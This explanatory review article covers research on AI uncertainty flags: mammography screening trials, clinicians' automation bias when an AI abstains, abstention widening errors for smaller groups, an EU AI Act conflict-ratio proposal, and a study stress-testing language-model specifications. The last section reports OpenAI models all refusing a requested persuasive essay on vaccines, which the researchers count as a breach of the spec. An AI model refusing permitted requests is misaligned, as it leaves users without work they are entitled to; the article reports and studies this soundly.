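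Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These rates amount to about 82 and 93 cancers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The headline that AI screening cut interval cancers by 12% therefore has weaker support from the trial than the claim that it was no worse by this measure.

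Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, according to epocrates, so the share of healthy women recalled for tests did not rise. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses, which found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening detected 29% more cancers.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can help allocate radiologists' time. But the mammograms that received a second reading were those rated most likely to show cancer, which are not necessarily the ones the AI classified with the least confidence.

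In 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a rule under which an AI decided whether to recall a woman only when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the other mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. They applied the rule to 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women in the Dutch screening programme, taken between 2003 and 2018. HealthManagement's *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations, with recall and cancer detection at about the usual level. Verboom told The ASCO Post that this requires an AI that estimates its own certainty as well as the probability of cancer.

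However, Healthcare in Europe reports that one of the study's uncertainty scores was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. This entropy can be the same whether all the models give middling probabilities or some give high ones and others low ones, so it does not single out underdetermined inputs. MASAI's rule gives extra attention to cases with the highest risk scores, while an entropy rule gives it to cases in the middle of the range. Neither study shows whether flagging disagreement between models would work better.

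The Dutch study also used past readings, so no radiologist knew that the AI's result was uncertain. In a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, Verboom said screening programmes were not yet ready to send women home without a radiologist looking at their mammograms.

### How people respond when the machine abstains

Simulations of this kind usually assume that a person will judge a flagged case as if no machine were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

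Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients, using descriptions drawn from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause this condition, alone or together, and each has its own standard treatment. The clinicians handled the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three causes, whether the scores were right or wrong. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any scores the researchers had chosen to withhold. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message was not an opinion about the patient.

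The results below cover only the diagnoses for which the AI's score was wrong and a few with correct scores that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect detector.

| | Treatment accuracy | Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | Missed treatments (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second row shows *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Clinicians were 62% accurate by themselves but only 50% accurate when they saw the AI's mistaken scores. When the AI abstained, unnecessary treatments returned to the level seen without AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they had with the wrong advice. Of every 100 needed treatments, they gave 69 without AI and 58 when it abstained.

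Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The causes they did see a score for may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but by only 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also had more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

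The gap in overall accuracy between the first and third rows was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may also take more care with a real patient than with a survey. But the test conditions favored abstention, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, which no detector in use can do. They withheld every wrong score, and only about 11% of the withheld scores were right. An earlier study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues found that, in a conservation task, deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI when it hid all of the AI's output for a case. The danger may be greatest when the system answers some questions about a case and leaves others blank.

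### Groups whose errors escape the flags

Flags can also direct attention away from the people a classifier serves worst. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, and they explain this using the *margin* of each answer. The margin is the classifier's confidence if the answer is right, and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 means even odds between two labels and 1 means a probability of about 88%. A classifier with a threshold of 1 abstains whenever the margin is between −1 and 1.

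Suppose a misleading feature affects the smaller of two groups of patients. Each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average margin is 1 for the larger group and −0.25 for the smaller one.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the classifier answers every case | 84% | 40% |
| Accuracy of its answers at a threshold of 1 | 96% | 32% |
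| Share of the classifier's errors that no reviewer sees | 14% | 38% |

Raising the threshold makes the classifier's answers more accurate for the larger group and less accurate for the smaller one. Abstention still prevents most of the errors in both groups if reviewers decide the referred cases correctly. But the remaining errors are concentrated in the smaller group, and because no reviewer sees them, they produce no new labels that could correct the classifier.

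Real classifiers behaved in much the same way. Jones and colleagues compared each one with an imaginary classifier that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the group with the lowest accuracy. A developer who checks only average accuracy would not notice this. Auditing a random sample of unflagged cases from each group would help, but it would give the reviewers more work.

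### Reporting conflicts under the EU AI Act

So far the flag has gone to whoever decides the case. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that European law gives developers a reason to pass on information about conflicts between models as well. Under the AI Act, an organisation that develops a system is its provider, and one that uses it is a deployer. The Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, education and medical devices.

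Frohnapfel and colleagues base their argument on three articles. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which they take to mean how well the system performs its intended task, not just its test-set score. Article 11, with Annex IV, requires technical documentation that covers accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers similar information "when appropriate". They argue that if equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for a person, none of them can predict reliably for that person, however good their average scores are.

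They propose reporting a *conflict ratio* for each person:

conflict ratio = models in the minority / all models in the Rashomon set

If 350 of 500 models reject an applicant and 150 accept, the conflict ratio is 0.3. The ratio ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A second measure, *δ-ambiguity*, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen value δ. When δ is zero, this measure equals the ambiguity measure of Marx and colleagues.

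A provider cannot usually train every model that performs well, but a small, varied set may be enough to show where such models disagree. In a test with artificial data, the models should have split evenly on half of the points. Much of this disagreement did not appear among ten thousand decision trees trained on the same examples, but nearly all of it appeared among two hundred trees that were each trained on a different random draw from the examples. Singh and colleagues likewise recommend resampling the data, rather than changing only the random seed, when a developer wants a more sensitive measure.

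For data on reoffending, another program had listed every sufficiently accurate tree of a simple type, more than 2 million in all. For 52% of the people, at least one of these trees disagreed with the rest. In a set of only 500 trees, there was disagreement for 48%. Sending all of those people to a reviewer would cover about half of all cases, so a deployer would need to set δ well above zero.

The technical result is useful, but the tests on artificial data and American employment data allowed models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best. The best model for the employment data was 77.6% accurate, so one with 67.6% accuracy could be included, and some of the conflicts may be false alarms. Frohnapfel and colleagues also warn that a ratio of zero may mean only that the set of models was not varied enough.

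The legal argument is weaker. The Act refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues present the conflict ratio as one possible way to comply, and they acknowledge that deployers are not currently required to check it for everyone. European standards bodies have not yet settled how providers should measure accuracy. The proposal also includes no test of how a caseworker would respond to a conflict ratio, which matters given the result with clinicians.

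Providers have more time to work this out than the paper assumes. It gives 2 August 2026 or 2027 as the start of most of the high-risk duties, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Finding gaps in written rules

Sometimes neither the training data nor the instructions settle the answer, as with the burnt-out hull that may or may not count as a tank. Developers of language models face this problem with their *model specifications*, documents that set out how a model should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), some of them staff of the AI companies Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, used disagreement between models to look for gaps in these documents.

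The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. One request asked for an unqualified promise to a company's board that moving to the cloud would cut costs by 50%. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers analysed about 300,000 of them.

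Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers for each request, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). An automated step then used the scale to score all twelve answers on each value. A scenario counted as high-disagreement if the standard deviation of the scores for either value was at least 1.5, for example if half the models scored 1 and half scored 4. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement.

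Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one public at the time. If five models answer differently and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. This happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, and 9.7% of the subset with the most disagreement. Someone looking for faults in the specification would therefore find about nine times as many candidates in that subset as in the same number of random scenarios.

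Some of these cases exposed a direct contradiction in the specification. Under it, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, the model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses.

The reviewers who judged compliance were also language models: Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.42. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most conflicts came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 reviewer passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving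 out established science made it inaccurate.

These conflicts show where the wording needs work, but they also make the main figures uncertain. The 9.7% figure is based on a majority vote of the reviewers, and it rises to 49.4% if one reviewer's complaint is enough to fail an answer. The increase with disagreement is therefore better established than the number of faults in the specification.

The search can also miss a fault when the models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider these refusals a breach of the specification's rules that no topic is off limits and that models should present any point of view on request. But refusing also follows from the rules on factual accuracy. They found this conflict only because they had also checked compliance in scenarios where the models hardly disagreed.
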